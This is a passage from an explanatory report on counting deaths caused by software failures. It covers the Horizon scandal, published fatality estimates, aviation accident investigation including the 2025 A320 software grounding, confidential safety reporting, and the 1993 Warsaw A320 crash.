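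In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. BCS, the professional institute for IT, replied that it was "increasingly unfit", Computer Weekly reported. In March 2026 Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House that France, Germany and India all had stricter rules and that their criminal courts had not "ground to a halt", as Parallel Parliament records. The minister preferred to change the court procedure rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Arbuthnot accepted this, but reluctantly, because new rules would leave the presumption in place.

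The judges and lawyers who write those rules were wary. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) warn of "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to establish in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The committee approved draft changes on computer evidence only so that ministers could consult the peers who had spoken in the debate. On June 29, more than two years after Parliament quashed the convictions, the committee made *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which took effect in October. Those rules do not include the draft changes.

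### Does a suicide after a false accusation count?

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who led the public inquiry into Horizon, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He wrote that at least 13 people, six of them former subpostmasters, may have taken their own lives because of the scandal. Another 59 people told the inquiry that they had considered suicide, and ten of them had attempted it. He considered it a real possibility that Horizon had led to all 13 deaths, but did not make a definite finding. He also found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce errors.

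The argument for counting these deaths starts from the "but for" test. If Horizon had shown the right balance, there would have been no shortfall and no accusation, and some of these people would probably still be alive. The harm came through auditors and prosecutors who believed what was on the screen. Under English law, suicide does not automatically break the chain of causation. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a maintenance engineer who had been badly injured by a machine in a car factory became severely depressed and killed himself almost six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable for his death.

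Those who would leave the deaths out can answer that a wrong balance is not dangerous in itself. An honest investigation would have turned it into a bookkeeping problem. For years, managers defended Horizon when they had grounds to doubt it, which is very different from the physicists in Panama, who did not know that their treatment times were wrong. Suicide also rarely has a single cause. Martin Griffiths, a subpostmaster from Cheshire who died in 2013, had been under pressure over shortfalls for years, but the Post Office had also held him partly responsible for money stolen in an armed robbery. And if distress caused by a computer's mistake is enough, a count might have to include suicides after a wrongly refused loan or benefit payment, which nobody could trace. (Suicides linked to chatbots are a different problem, because the program itself was talking to the person who died.)

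Managers share the blame, but that doesn't mean the software played no part. The risk of an endless list is a reason to demand good evidence in each case, not to exclude every death that is hard to trace. A Horizon suicide should therefore count if the shortfall was false and the person would probably have lived without the accusation. It should go under a separate heading from deaths like those at Tyler because the corrective actions are different. An engineer could have prevented the Tyler deaths by fitting a protective circuit. A court could have protected the subpostmasters, even with the defects still in Horizon, by making the Post Office prove that its figures were right.

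## Estimates of how many people software has killed

Published totals of deaths caused by software differ partly because researchers count cases like the Horizon suicides differently, and partly because they use different methods. Lists of known cases contain between about 400 and 1,100 deaths worldwide. Estimates that scale up from a sample or from hospital statistics are much higher. One is about 15,000 deaths over 32 years, and another is 880 deaths a year in England alone.

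### Lists of known cases

MacKenzie found 1,075 deaths up to the end of 1992, plus the "tens" of cancer patients in North Staffordshire. He went through every issue of *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which the American computer scientist Peter Neumann collected reports of computer failures. For each fatal case, he looked for an official inquiry or an independent investigation. If he found neither, he usually kept the case unless it was wholly implausible that a computer had played an important part, and he marked the evidence as poor.

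| Main cause | Deaths | Largest incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Physical fault or radio interference | 48 | US military helicopter crashes (22); sinking of HMS *Sheffield* (20) |
| Software error | 30 | Dhahran (28); Therac-25 (2) |
| Interaction between people and computers | 988 plus "tens" | Three airliners (816) |
| Too little information to say | 9 | None above 2 |

Software error accounts for only 3 percent of the deaths MacKenzie counted, or 30 people, and 28 of them were soldiers killed at Dhahran. He attributed all 28 deaths to the software, but a working Patriot might have missed the Scud. Allowing for that, the expected number of deaths due to the software at Dhahran is between 2 and 17, which would reduce his figure for software error from 30 to between 4 and 19.

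The total depends far more on the three airliners, which account for 76 percent of it. In 1979 a sightseeing flight crashed in Antarctica after a failure to communicate about a change to its navigation system. In 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, apparently because the autopilot was following the compass instead of the navigation system. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computers had correctly tracked the plane climbing, but the crew thought it was descending towards them, and their large display could not show altitude in real time. Attributing all three to human error would reduce the total to 259 deaths.

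MacKenzie estimated the total at 1,100 ± 1,000, with the margin based on his own judgement rather than statistics. He thought that only a bizarre definition could bring the total much below 100. He knew he had missed many deaths in factories, since he had systematic figures only for Britain and France for a few years. But such accidents usually kill one person at a time. For the true total to be more than 1,000 above his estimate by a wide margin, he would have had to overlook a disaster that killed hundreds, and he doubted that Neumann's many correspondents would all have missed one.

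A later list, *Software-Related Fatal Failures* (Sycofyllos and Enoiu, 2021), draws mainly on the same reports. It contains 73 fatal accidents from 1978 to 2014, about two a year, in which software was considered a "crucial contributing factor". The figure counts accidents rather than deaths. The list groups the accidents by cause (physical faults, software, a combination of the two, interaction between users and software, or insufficient data) and grades the evidence for each as good, poor or controversial.

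Both lists rely on Neumann's collection, so they share its gaps, and agreement between them is weak confirmation. Neumann (2015) warned in *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* that many recent cases were missing because the file had become "increasingly labor intensive" to maintain. He included mainly cases that were already public and knew of others that had not been made public.

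NASA engineers compiled a list of incidents to learn how flight software goes wrong rather than to count deaths. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop analysed 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly and might, in hindsight, have been written differently. Seven of them (13 percent) killed a total of 403 people, including 346 in the two 737 MAX crashes.

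The 13 percent is the share of listed incidents that were fatal, not the chance that a software failure will kill someone. More than half of the incidents involved spacecraft, and none of those was fatal. The list also includes three medical cases, chosen because they were well known, and all three were fatal. Without the medical and commercial cases, 4 of 49 incidents were fatal, or 8 percent. Some of the death counts are also doubtful. Prokop gives four deaths for the Therac-25, where the best evidence supports three, and 15 for Panama, where it supports at least 18.

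In 85 percent of the incidents, including all seven fatal ones, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping. Prokop points out, usefully for people who build spacecraft, that wrong output is harder to catch than a silent computer, which a simple timer can detect. The list can't show that software rarely kills by stopping, because it contains no failures of ambulance dispatch or emergency calls. It includes the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada as a silent failure whose only listed effect was a loss of power, but the trade publication eWeek included the same blackout in its own list of fatal software failures, with three deaths.

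The largest entries on eWeek's list show how much a single decision about counting can change an estimate. They include 225 deaths in the Korean Air crash on Guam, where technicians had wrongly configured the low-altitude warning system, and 159 in an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A jury found the maker of the plane's flight-management system 17 percent responsible for the Cali crash. Under the "but for" test, the software caused either all 159 deaths or none, depending on whether the passengers would have lived with better software. Applying the jury's percentage would instead give 27 deaths, but that percentage reflects a decision about who should pay.

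### Scaling up from the news

The estimate of 15,000 comes from newspapers and trade magazines. For *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News*, Ko, Dosono and Duriseti (2014) searched three archives for English-language articles published between 1980 and 2012 that contained the word "glitch". They tested eight words and chose "glitch" because "bug" usually meant an insect or an illness and "error" often turned up in sports reports. A program then grouped the 386,381 articles into 58,577 stories, each about one event.

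The researchers could not read every story, so they coded a sample of 6,705 by hand, which took about 1,000 hours. Of these, 3,977 were about software problems, and 47 reported deaths due at least partly to software, at least 1,691 in total. If the same proportion of all the stories concerned software problems, the archives held about 35,000 such stories, 8.8 times as many as the sample did. Multiplying 1,691 by 8.8 gives an estimate of about 15,000 deaths.

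The multiplication is valid only for a random sample, and the 6,705 stories were not one. Ko and colleagues deliberately included every story with six or more articles and added a random selection of the smaller ones. The deadliest story in the sample involved 270 deaths and almost certainly got more than five articles, so it should be counted only once. The calculation counts it nearly nine times, which adds about 2,100 deaths that nobody reported. The same must be true of most of the other large crashes, so 15,000 is probably much too high as an estimate of deaths reported in these archives.

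The figure could still be too low as an estimate of deaths worldwide. The search missed articles that used a phrase such as "computer error" without the word "glitch", and all articles in other languages. Journalists also can't report failures that a company or hospital has kept quiet. On the other hand, they sometimes blame software too readily. For one story, about sudden acceleration in Toyotas, the researchers cite a newspaper's figure of 102 deaths, but many of those drivers may have pressed the wrong pedal.

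Language models have since made this kind of work much cheaper. In *FAIL*, Anandayuvaraj, Tewari and colleagues (2024) used one to find 2,457 software failures in coverage by 11 news outlets from 2010 to 2022, and to record whether the consequences included death. Adding another year of news costs about $50. When the researchers checked the system against 31 failures they had analysed by hand, it had extracted 90 percent of the facts. This could solve Neumann's problem of keeping a list up to date, but it will not find deaths that no journalist connected with software.

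### Where the figure of 880 a year comes from

Thomas and Thimbleby started from hospitals instead of individual cases. They reached their figure in three steps:

1. One study suggested that preventable mistakes in hospitals contribute to 440,000 deaths a year in the United States.
2. The United Kingdom has about a fifth as many people (65 million against 325 million), so the equivalent figure is 88,000.
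3. If 1 percent of those deaths involve defects or inefficiencies in computer systems, that makes 880.

They describe the 880 deaths as occurring in England, but the 88,000 figure covers the whole United Kingdom. England has about 84 percent of the UK's population, so its figure should be about 740. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the first and third steps.

The 1 percent is an assumption, which Thomas and Thimbleby call conservative. They chose it after citing the share of incidents that involve computers in Australia, 0.2 percent, and in the United States, almost 25 percent. The 440,000 is at the high end. They also cite official British records, which show only 10,800 events a year that cause death or serious harm, though they believe that many more go unreported. The table shows the third step repeated with each of these numbers.

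| Share involving computers | Of 88,000 deaths | Of 10,800 recorded events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 176 | 22 |
| 1% | 880 | 108 |
| 25% | 22,000 | 2,700 |

The estimates range from 22 to 22,000. The last column is too high even if its assumptions are right, because it includes patients who were seriously harmed but survived. The bottom row is also not credible, because the 25 percent is a share of medication errors alone. Without that row, the highest estimate is still 40 times the lowest.

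Even if the 1 percent were right, the 880 would not all be attributable deaths. The original 440,000 are deaths to which a mistake contributed, and many of those patients might have died anyway. The estimate therefore uses the loose definition, which would count all 45 patients who died after the imaginary prescribing outage, not just the 15 who died because of it.

A similar calculation for American medical devices gives a much lower figure. According to the National Research Council, the FDA's MAUDE database recorded almost 30,000 deaths from device failures between 1985 and 2005, and faulty software caused 7.7 percent of device recalls from 1992 to 1998. If software also caused 7.7 percent of the deaths, that would be about 2,300 over 20 years, or 115 a year. Thomas and Thimbleby's method gives 4,400 a year for the United States, almost 40 times as many. Part of the difference arises because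 their figure covers every computer in a hospital, not just medical devices, and because MAUDE misses many deaths. But the lower estimate is no more reliable than theirs, because a recall can involve a defect that never hurt anyone, so the share of recalls due to software is weak evidence of the share of deaths.

### Floors and guesses

A list of known cases gives a minimum, because it includes only deaths that someone has publicly connected with software, but the minimum is reliable only if every case belongs on the list. A strict list, limited to the deaths with the best evidence, includes 346 in the 737 MAX crashes, at least 18 in Panama, two from the Therac-25 in Tyler and one in Tempe, for a total of 367. A generous list adds the deaths from the MAX, Panama, Tempe, Guam and Cali to MacKenzie's 1,075, along with nine in two other plane crashes on NASA's list, for a total of about 1,800.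 The true number of deaths since the 1970s is very likely above 367, and probably above 1,800 if one accepts the looser rules.

An extrapolation can be too high or too low, and nobody can tell by how much unless the numbers multiplied to produce it were measured. Thomas and Thimbleby used the figure of 880 to argue that the subject deserves research, and it is best read that way. They noted that there had been almost no systematic study of whether computer faults harm patients. When the FDA reported on computer-related incidents in 2010, it knew of 44 injuries and six deaths. It is quite possible that the real number of deaths is in the hundreds each year, but nobody has shown that it is.

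A fairly small study could narrow the range. Among 1,000 randomly chosen preventable deaths, investigators would expect to find computers involved in about two if the share is 0.2 percent, ten if it is 1 percent, and 250 if it is 25 percent. However, they would need the logs and someone able to recognise a computer fault in them.

### Why counts do not show how dangerous software is

A count of deaths measures risk only when it is divided by the number of uses, flights or patients. Suppose hospitals report 20 deaths linked to one make of dialysis machine and five linked to another. If they used the first for 10 million treatments and the second for one million, the second is more dangerous, with five deaths per million treatments compared with two.

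Incident reports rarely allow even this simple calculation because they "do not capture numerators or denominators", according to a review that Thomas and Thimbleby quote. The numerator is missing because staff report only some of the deaths, and the denominator is missing because nobody records how often they used the equipment safely. MacKenzie had the same problem. To calculate a risk, he would have needed the total use of computerised radiotherapy machines, the distance flown by planes that relied on automatic navigation, and the hours people had worked near robots. He also doubted that one overall rate for such different activities would mean anything. He could only compare raw totals. Even 2,000 deaths worldwide in all the years up to 1992 would be fewer than the 4,274 people killed on British roads in 1992 alone.

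The lack of a denominator also makes trends hard to interpret. Ko and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the share of stories that reported deaths, while Anandayuvaraj and colleagues found that the consequences of reported failures had become more severe since 2010. Both compared serious failures with other failures in the news, not with how much people used software. If news outlets cover fewer minor outages, the share of stories that report deaths will rise even if no more people die. People also use far more software now than in 1980, so the number of deaths could grow even if each use became safer.

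Precautions outside the software may also have done much to keep the totals low. MacKenzie was puzzled that a technology so full of errors had killed so few people. He concluded that engineers had distrusted computers and so kept them out of the most dangerous roles or backed them up with hardware interlocks. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 support his explanation. They shared a defect, but it killed people only on the Therac-25, which lacked the protective circuits. If designers come to trust software more and remove such protections, past totals will be a poor guide to future ones.

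### Deaths that software prevents

None of these totals subtracts the lives that software saves. When MacKenzie wrote, the most common cause of death in scheduled air travel was a crew flying a working plane into the ground. He thought fairly simple automatic warnings could prevent many of these crashes. The Guam crash is on eWeek's list because such a warning was not working. Before such warnings existed, people would have blamed the pilots for the same crash, and no list of software failures would have included it. As people depend more on software for protection, more of the remaining deaths will be attributed to software failures, even if fewer people die overall.

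Lives saved should therefore be counted separately. Researchers estimated that the ordering system at Stanford's children's hospital prevented 36 deaths, while mortality at Pittsburgh after a similar change suggests about 21 extra deaths. The net gain of about 15 lives might help a government decide whether hospitals should buy such systems, but it would hide the delays at Pittsburgh, which the hospital could have fixed without giving up the system.

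Prevented deaths are also harder to count, since nobody can name the people who would have died. Researchers have to compare the software with whatever people would have used instead. MacKenzie thought this might be possible for radiotherapy and perhaps for civil aviation. He saw no way to do it for missile defence, because it is hard to imagine intercepting a ballistic missile without a computer.

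## How aviation investigates accidents and near misses

Usually nobody has the job of looking for deaths caused by software, but airline crashes are an exception. After a crash, a public body takes charge of the wreckage and recordings, works out what happened, including what any software did, and usually publishes its findings. American pilots, controllers and mechanics also file more than 100,000 confidential reports a year about mistakes and close calls.

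A recent case shows how the process works when investigators suspect software. On October 30, 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when the nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected it after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from BEA, France's accident investigation agency. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but the jolt injured 18 passengers and four flight attendants, none of them seriously, according to the US investigators' preliminary account, republished by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa. Within a month, regulators had forbidden airlines to carry passengers on thousands of similar planes until the software was changed.

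### Who investigates

The NTSB opened an investigation the day after the flight. The international rules for investigations are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, or, over international waters, the country that registered the plane. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Investigators may not apportion blame or liability, because people who expect to be blamed have a good reason to keep quiet.

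Annex 13 does not stop prosecutors from bringing their own case. After a Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, a French court convicted an American mechanic of involuntary manslaughter because of a metal strip that had fallen off another airline's plane. An appeal court cleared him in 2012.

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes the board as an independent agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. The board cannot fine an airline or ground a plane. The FAA can do both, but it also approves aircraft designs, so investigators often need to examine the FAA's own decisions, as they did after the 737 MAX crashes.

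The board does not have experts on every component, so it appoints "parties", organisations that know the equipment or the operation. For the JetBlue flight, it chose the FAA, the airline and the pilots' union. France, where Airbus is based, sent a representative, with technical advisers from Airbus, the component maker Thales and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Parties help to collect the facts, but only the board decides on the cause.

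A weakness of this arrangement is that the companies that understand the equipment best also have the most to lose. Thales examined the plane's flight-control computers at its own site in France, with NTSB investigators present, and Airbus did the analysis that pointed to the software. Airbus did report a problem in its own product, but outsiders still have to take the company's word for much of the explanation.

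### From the recorders to a cause

Airliners carry two recorders in cases that can survive a crash and a fire. One stores data such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls, and the other stores sound from the cockpit. Pilots accept the microphones partly because the law limits how the recordings may be used. The NTSB may publish a transcript of the relevant parts but not the audio. Annex 13 requires countries to reserve such recordings for the investigation unless a court or other authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm it could do to future investigations.

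JetBlue's technicians used the flight data to trace the problem to one of the plane's two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs. These computers move the surfaces that make the plane pitch and roll, following commands from the pilots or the autopilot. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes JetBlue's fault report to the FAA. The technicians replaced the computer, ran a test, found no other faults and cleared the plane to fly. If the matter had ended there, thousands of other planes would have kept the same software.

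At the end of an investigation, the NTSB states a probable cause and often lists contributing factors, as it did for the Uber crash in Tempe. Lawyers cannot use the board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use much of the factual evidence behind them.

Many countries publish final reports late or not at all. Under Annex 13, they should publish one within a year if possible. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, found that countries had released final reports for about 58 percent of the airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and for only about 41 percent of the fatal ones, according to the trade magazine Airways. Some of the missing reports are probably just late, but other airlines can't learn from them until they are published.

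*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* says that published accident reports implicating software rarely contain enough detail for general lessons, but it does draw one from the crash of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw in 1993. The software was meant to prevent pilots from using reverse thrust, which slows a plane on the runway, while the plane was still in the air. Its designers treated turning wheels as the sign that the plane had landed. In simplified form, the plane skidded on a film of water, the wheels did not turn, the software blocked reverse thrust and the plane ran off the end of the runway. The lesson is that designers should write the requirement in terms of what matters, which is whether the plane is on the ground, and then ask whether wheel rotation is a reliable sign of it.

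### Recommendations and directives

Investigators can only recommend changes. The US Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, has 90 days to answer a recommendation from the NTSB, and it may refuse if it gives reasons. One argument for separating investigation from regulation is that regulators have to weigh the cost of a rule against the lives it might save. Another is that a board that wrote the rules would have to judge its own work after a crash.

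The drawback is that safety recommendations can take years to become rules. In 2018 the NTSB recommended that cockpit voice recorders keep 25 hours of sound instead of two. The FAA proposed this five years later, but only for newly built planes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the recorder overwrote the audio of the event before anyone saved it. Congress then required the longer recorders on existing airliners as well.

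A regulator that finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft can issue a binding airworthiness directive. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the current order on the A320, states the general rule that "no person may operate an aircraft to which an AD applies" except as the directive requires. The regulator can act before investigators settle on a probable cause, as it did in the A320 case.

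### The A320 order of November 2025

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2025 | JetBlue flight 1230 pitches down and diverts to Tampa |
| October 31 | The NTSB opens its investigation |
| November 28 | Airbus tells airlines to remove a version of the ELAC software; EASA and the FAA issue emergency directives |
| November 29 | EASA's directive takes effect, and airlines must make the change before each affected plane's next flight |
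| December 1 | Fewer than 100 of about 6,000 planes still need the change |
| January 29, 2026 | The NTSB publishes its preliminary report |
| July 8, 2026 | EASA replaces the emergency directive with an updated one |

Airbus suspected L104, a recent version of the ELAC software. EASA warned that, in the worst case, an affected computer could move the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, far enough to put more force on the plane than its structure could bear. Airlines had to go back to the previous version, L103+. Before doing so, they could make up to three flights without passengers to get an affected plane to a workshop.

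The change was quick for many planes. AeroMorning, a trade publication, reported Airbus's estimate that loading the old software or swapping the computers would take about three hours per plane. The National (2025) reported that about two thirds of the affected planes needed only the old software, while hundreds might need new hardware and spend weeks on the ground. That fear seems to have been exaggerated, since Airbus (2025) counted fewer than 100 unmodified planes three days after the order.

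The FAA normally publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before adopting it, but this time it used an exception for urgent cases and sent the emergency order directly to owners and operators. The formal version, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), was published on January 5, more than five weeks later. It covers 2,007 American planes, of which about 550 had the suspect configuration. The FAA estimated labour at $255 per plane, or $140,250 for those 550. The estimate excludes parts, for which the FAA had no figure, and the cost of flights cancelled over the busiest US travel weekend of the year.

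The regulators acted after a single event in which nobody was seriously injured. Their decision was easier because airlines could return to an older version of the software that they had already used, which made the order a small burden compared with the risk. After the Lion Air crash in 2018, Boeing and the FAA had no earlier version of MCAS to restore.

EASA's July directive still bans L104 but lets airlines install any later version that Airbus approves, instead of only L103+. It also requires them to amend the flight manual.

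### Was it radiation?

The cause is still uncertain. Airbus (2025) announced on the day of the order that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. High-energy particles from the sun and deep space reach planes at cruising altitude, and a single particle can change a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, in a computer's memory. Engineers call this a single event upset.

Software can protect against such an upset, even though the upset happens in the hardware. Daniels (2026), who worked on the software for the landing gear of the Airbus A380, explains how in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*. That software stored three copies of every critical value, one of them with all the 0s and 1s reversed. If a particle changed one copy, the program could detect that it no longer matched the other two and restore it. This was an extra precaution. The main protection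 is to have several computers do the same calculation, so that the others can outvote one that gets it wrong.

Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other computer did not check, and that the program did not protect the function's data well enough. He admits that this is a guess, because Airbus has published no details. According to a post on a safety engineers' mailing list, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Thales told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software for the function in question.

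In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), radiation specialists Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer questioned the description of the radiation as "intense". Radiation at the plane's altitude was normal on October 30, the day of the upset. It rose to almost ten times the normal level 12 days later, on November 11. They agreed that particles can make aircraft electronics malfunction, and thought the event "uncannily similar" to one on a Qantas Airbus A330 in 2008 that badly injured many people.

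If a particle was responsible, the normal radiation level makes the emergency order easier to justify, because planes with L104 were at risk on any day, not just during solar storms. But the normal level also weakens the evidence that radiation was the cause. A chance upset leaves little trace, and the public evidence so far is mainly Airbus's analysis and the fact that the fault appeared soon after a software change. The NTSB was still investigating when Daniels wrote in May 2026, and EASA's July directive calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

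FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that Airbus developed L104 to protect the A320 against loss of control in flight. Engineers on the mailing list were astonished that a company could get a system right and then introduce a fault while improving it. Such faults are common in medical devices. The National Research Council cites an FDA study of 242 recalls due to faulty software between 1992 and 1998. In 192 of them, almost 80 percent, manufacturers had introduced the defects while changing the software after its release.

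### TWA flight 514 and confidential reporting

An investigation starts after something has visibly gone wrong, but many near misses cause no damage or injuries, and only the people involved know about them. A crash near Washington in 1974 showed what can happen when what they know does not reach others.

On December 1 of that year, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was safe. The plane hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. The NTSB learned that a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer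 Skies* (2026) recounts.

The FAA decided to collect such warnings across the whole industry but doubted that pilots would report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's view that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". NASA had experts on human error and no power to punish anyone, so the FAA paid it to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

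Anyone can send in a report. An analyst with experience in the relevant part of aviation reads it and removes whatever could identify the reporter, but keeps the details that explain what happened. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing. Some reports then go into a public database. If a report suggests a hazard that needs action, NASA alerts the airport, manufacturer or authority responsible, but it cannot make them act.

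People who file reports get limited protection in return. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who filed it. Under Advisory Circular 00-46F, the FAA also waives the fine or licence suspension for breaking a rule if the person filed within 10 days, did not break the rule deliberately, and had not been found in violation by the FAA during the previous five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and the waiver also does not apply if the event suggests that the person is not competent to fly. Even when the waiver applies, the FAA can still record a violation if it has other evidence, such as radar data.

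NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and sent out 36 alerts. Since 1976 it has issued about one alert for every 280 reports.

Like the FDA's reports on medical devices, these figures cannot show how common a hazard is, with the added problem that people choose whether to report. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which helps smaller operators run a similar scheme, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying might have become safer, that winter weather might have raised the January figure, or that people might have been reporting less. The ASRS has the same problem, and its promise of a waiver probably attracts more reports from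 people who think they have broken a rule than from those who have only seen a badly designed screen. Reports can still reveal that a hazard exists, which is what the pilots of flight 514 needed to know.

### Just culture and its critics

The protection for ASRS reporters is an early example of what safety specialists now call a just culture. A 2014 European Union regulation defines this as a culture in which people are not punished for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. A common test is whether a colleague with the same training might have done the same thing in the same situation, because if so, punishing one person will not prevent a recurrence.

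Critics object that waiving penalties for pilots who report their mistakes shields negligence. Under the FAA's rules, two equally careless pilots can make the same mistake, and the one who files a form within 10 days keeps flying while the other loses her licence for a month. This unequal treatment is hard to defend as just, but waiving some penalties is easier to defend as a way for the FAA to learn about hazards it would otherwise never hear of. The public benefits least when the FAA already has the evidence, because it then waives the penalty and may learn little new. But the conditions exclude deliberate violations, repeat offenders and accidents, so the FAA mainly forgives occasional honest mistakes that did no serious harm.

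Deciding what counts as gross negligence is harder. Whoever judges usually knows the outcome, which the worker did not know at the time, and an employer or regulator may prefer to blame one worker. The FAA, for example, had an interest in doing so after the 2004 radio failure at Palmdale, because it ran the service that failed.

### Palmdale: a known defect and a missed restart

The voice system at the Palmdale control centre shut itself down at about 4:30 p.m. on September 14, 2004, after staff missed the restart due every 30 days. Gruber (2004), quoting a report in Techworld, traces the defect to Windows servers that had replaced the original Unix servers over the previous three years. The Windows servers shut down after 49.7 days of continuous use. This limit probably came from a 32-bit millisecond counter, which runs out after the same length of time.

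By that calculation, the last restart had been in late July, and the next was almost three weeks overdue. A union official said that the employee responsible had not been properly trained and that the system had shut down without warning. An alarm on the fortieth day would have left more than a week to act.

The backup should have made the missed restart harmless, but it "was not configured properly", the FAA admitted in a statement quoted in The New York Sun's *Computer Glitch Leads to Havoc in the Skies*. Controllers could still see the planes on radar, but the radios were silent for three hours. The failure disrupted about 800 flights across the country. Three workers filed injury claims, saying they were traumatised by watching planes converge without being able to warn the pilots.

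How close the planes came is disputed. Pilots and controllers reported at least five near misses, while an FAA spokesman called the union's claims "wildly overstated", according to AVweb's *Humans (Not Equipment) Blamed For Radio Failure*. The Los Angeles Times' *Human Errors Silenced Airports* reports that an airliner and a cargo plane each came much closer to a small corporate jet than the rules allow, and that at least one pilot had to take corrective action. The FAA did not believe that lives had been at risk. That is difficult to accept, because for three hours controllers could not prevent collisions in the usual way, by telling pilots to turn or climb.

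Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Probe Radio Failure* reported that the FAA sent a team to find out why the technician had missed the restart and why the backup had the wrong settings. Both questions were reasonable, but they were about technicians' mistakes. An independent investigator would also have asked why the FAA had put servers with a known time limit into service, and why for months the only safeguard was one person remembering to restart them. The FAA blamed human error and said, correctly, that following its procedures would have prevented the failure. But a timely restart would also have prevented the tracking failure at Dhahran.

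Under the just culture test, another technician with the same poor training could easily have missed the same restart. Punishing this one would not have protected the other centres still waiting for the patch. In the A320 case, regulators required airlines to remove the suspect software before carrying passengers again, rather than asking crews to work around it. It would have been harder for the FAA to close the airspace over southern California until a patch was ready, but it could have tested the backup and added an alarm.

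## Methods for finding the causes of an accident

The FAA's inquiry into the Palmdale radio failure showed that what investigators find depends on the questions they ask. They have several methods for choosing those questions. The crash of Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw in 1993 is a good case for comparing these methods, because the plane had no broken parts before the crash and the main facts are undisputed.

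### Lufthansa flight 2904

On September 14, 1993, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt with 70 people aboard landed at Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airport. Earlier crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can reduce a plane's lift, so the pilots came in fast. Lufthansa's manual allowed them to add 20 knots to the normal 130, but they added about 29. The tower had reported a light wind, partly from ahead, but by touchdown the plane had an 18-knot tailwind, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right main wheels touched the runway first.

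This timeline follows the official account, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

| Seconds after first contact | Metres from start of runway | Ground speed (knots) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 170 | The right main wheels touch the runway |
| 4 | 1,113 | 164 | The pilots select full reverse thrust, without effect |
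| 9 | 1,525 | 154 | The left main leg takes weight, and the software unlocks the spoilers and reversers |
| 13 | 1,830 | 136 | The wheel brakes start to work |
| 31 | 2,800 | 72 | The plane leaves the runway |
| 34 | 2,890 | 58 | The plane hits an embankment and catches fire |

The A320 had three ways to slow down, and all of them depended on signs that it had landed. The spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift, opened only if each main landing gear leg was carrying at least 6,300 kilograms, or if the wheels on both sides were turning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots. Reverse thrust required weight on both legs, regardless of wheel speed. The wheel brakes worked only if the wheels were spinning.

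The engineer Clive Leyman estimated in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) that the wings were still holding up about 50 of the plane's 59 tonnes when the nose wheel came down. The spoilers would have pressed the plane onto its wheels, but they were locked until the plane's weight was on the wheels or the wheels were turning fast, and the pilots could not override the lock. Water on the runway kept the wheels from gripping and spinning up.

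The captain in the right-hand seat died on impact, and one passenger died in the smoke. The Polish commission gave the cause as "incorrect decisions and actions of the flight crew". It added that the braking design and gaps in the manual had affected what the crew did.

### The five whys

The simplest method is to ask why the accident happened, then ask why about the answer, and so on about five times. Investigators at New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority use it, according to the authority's magazine, Vector (2020). For Warsaw, it might go like this:

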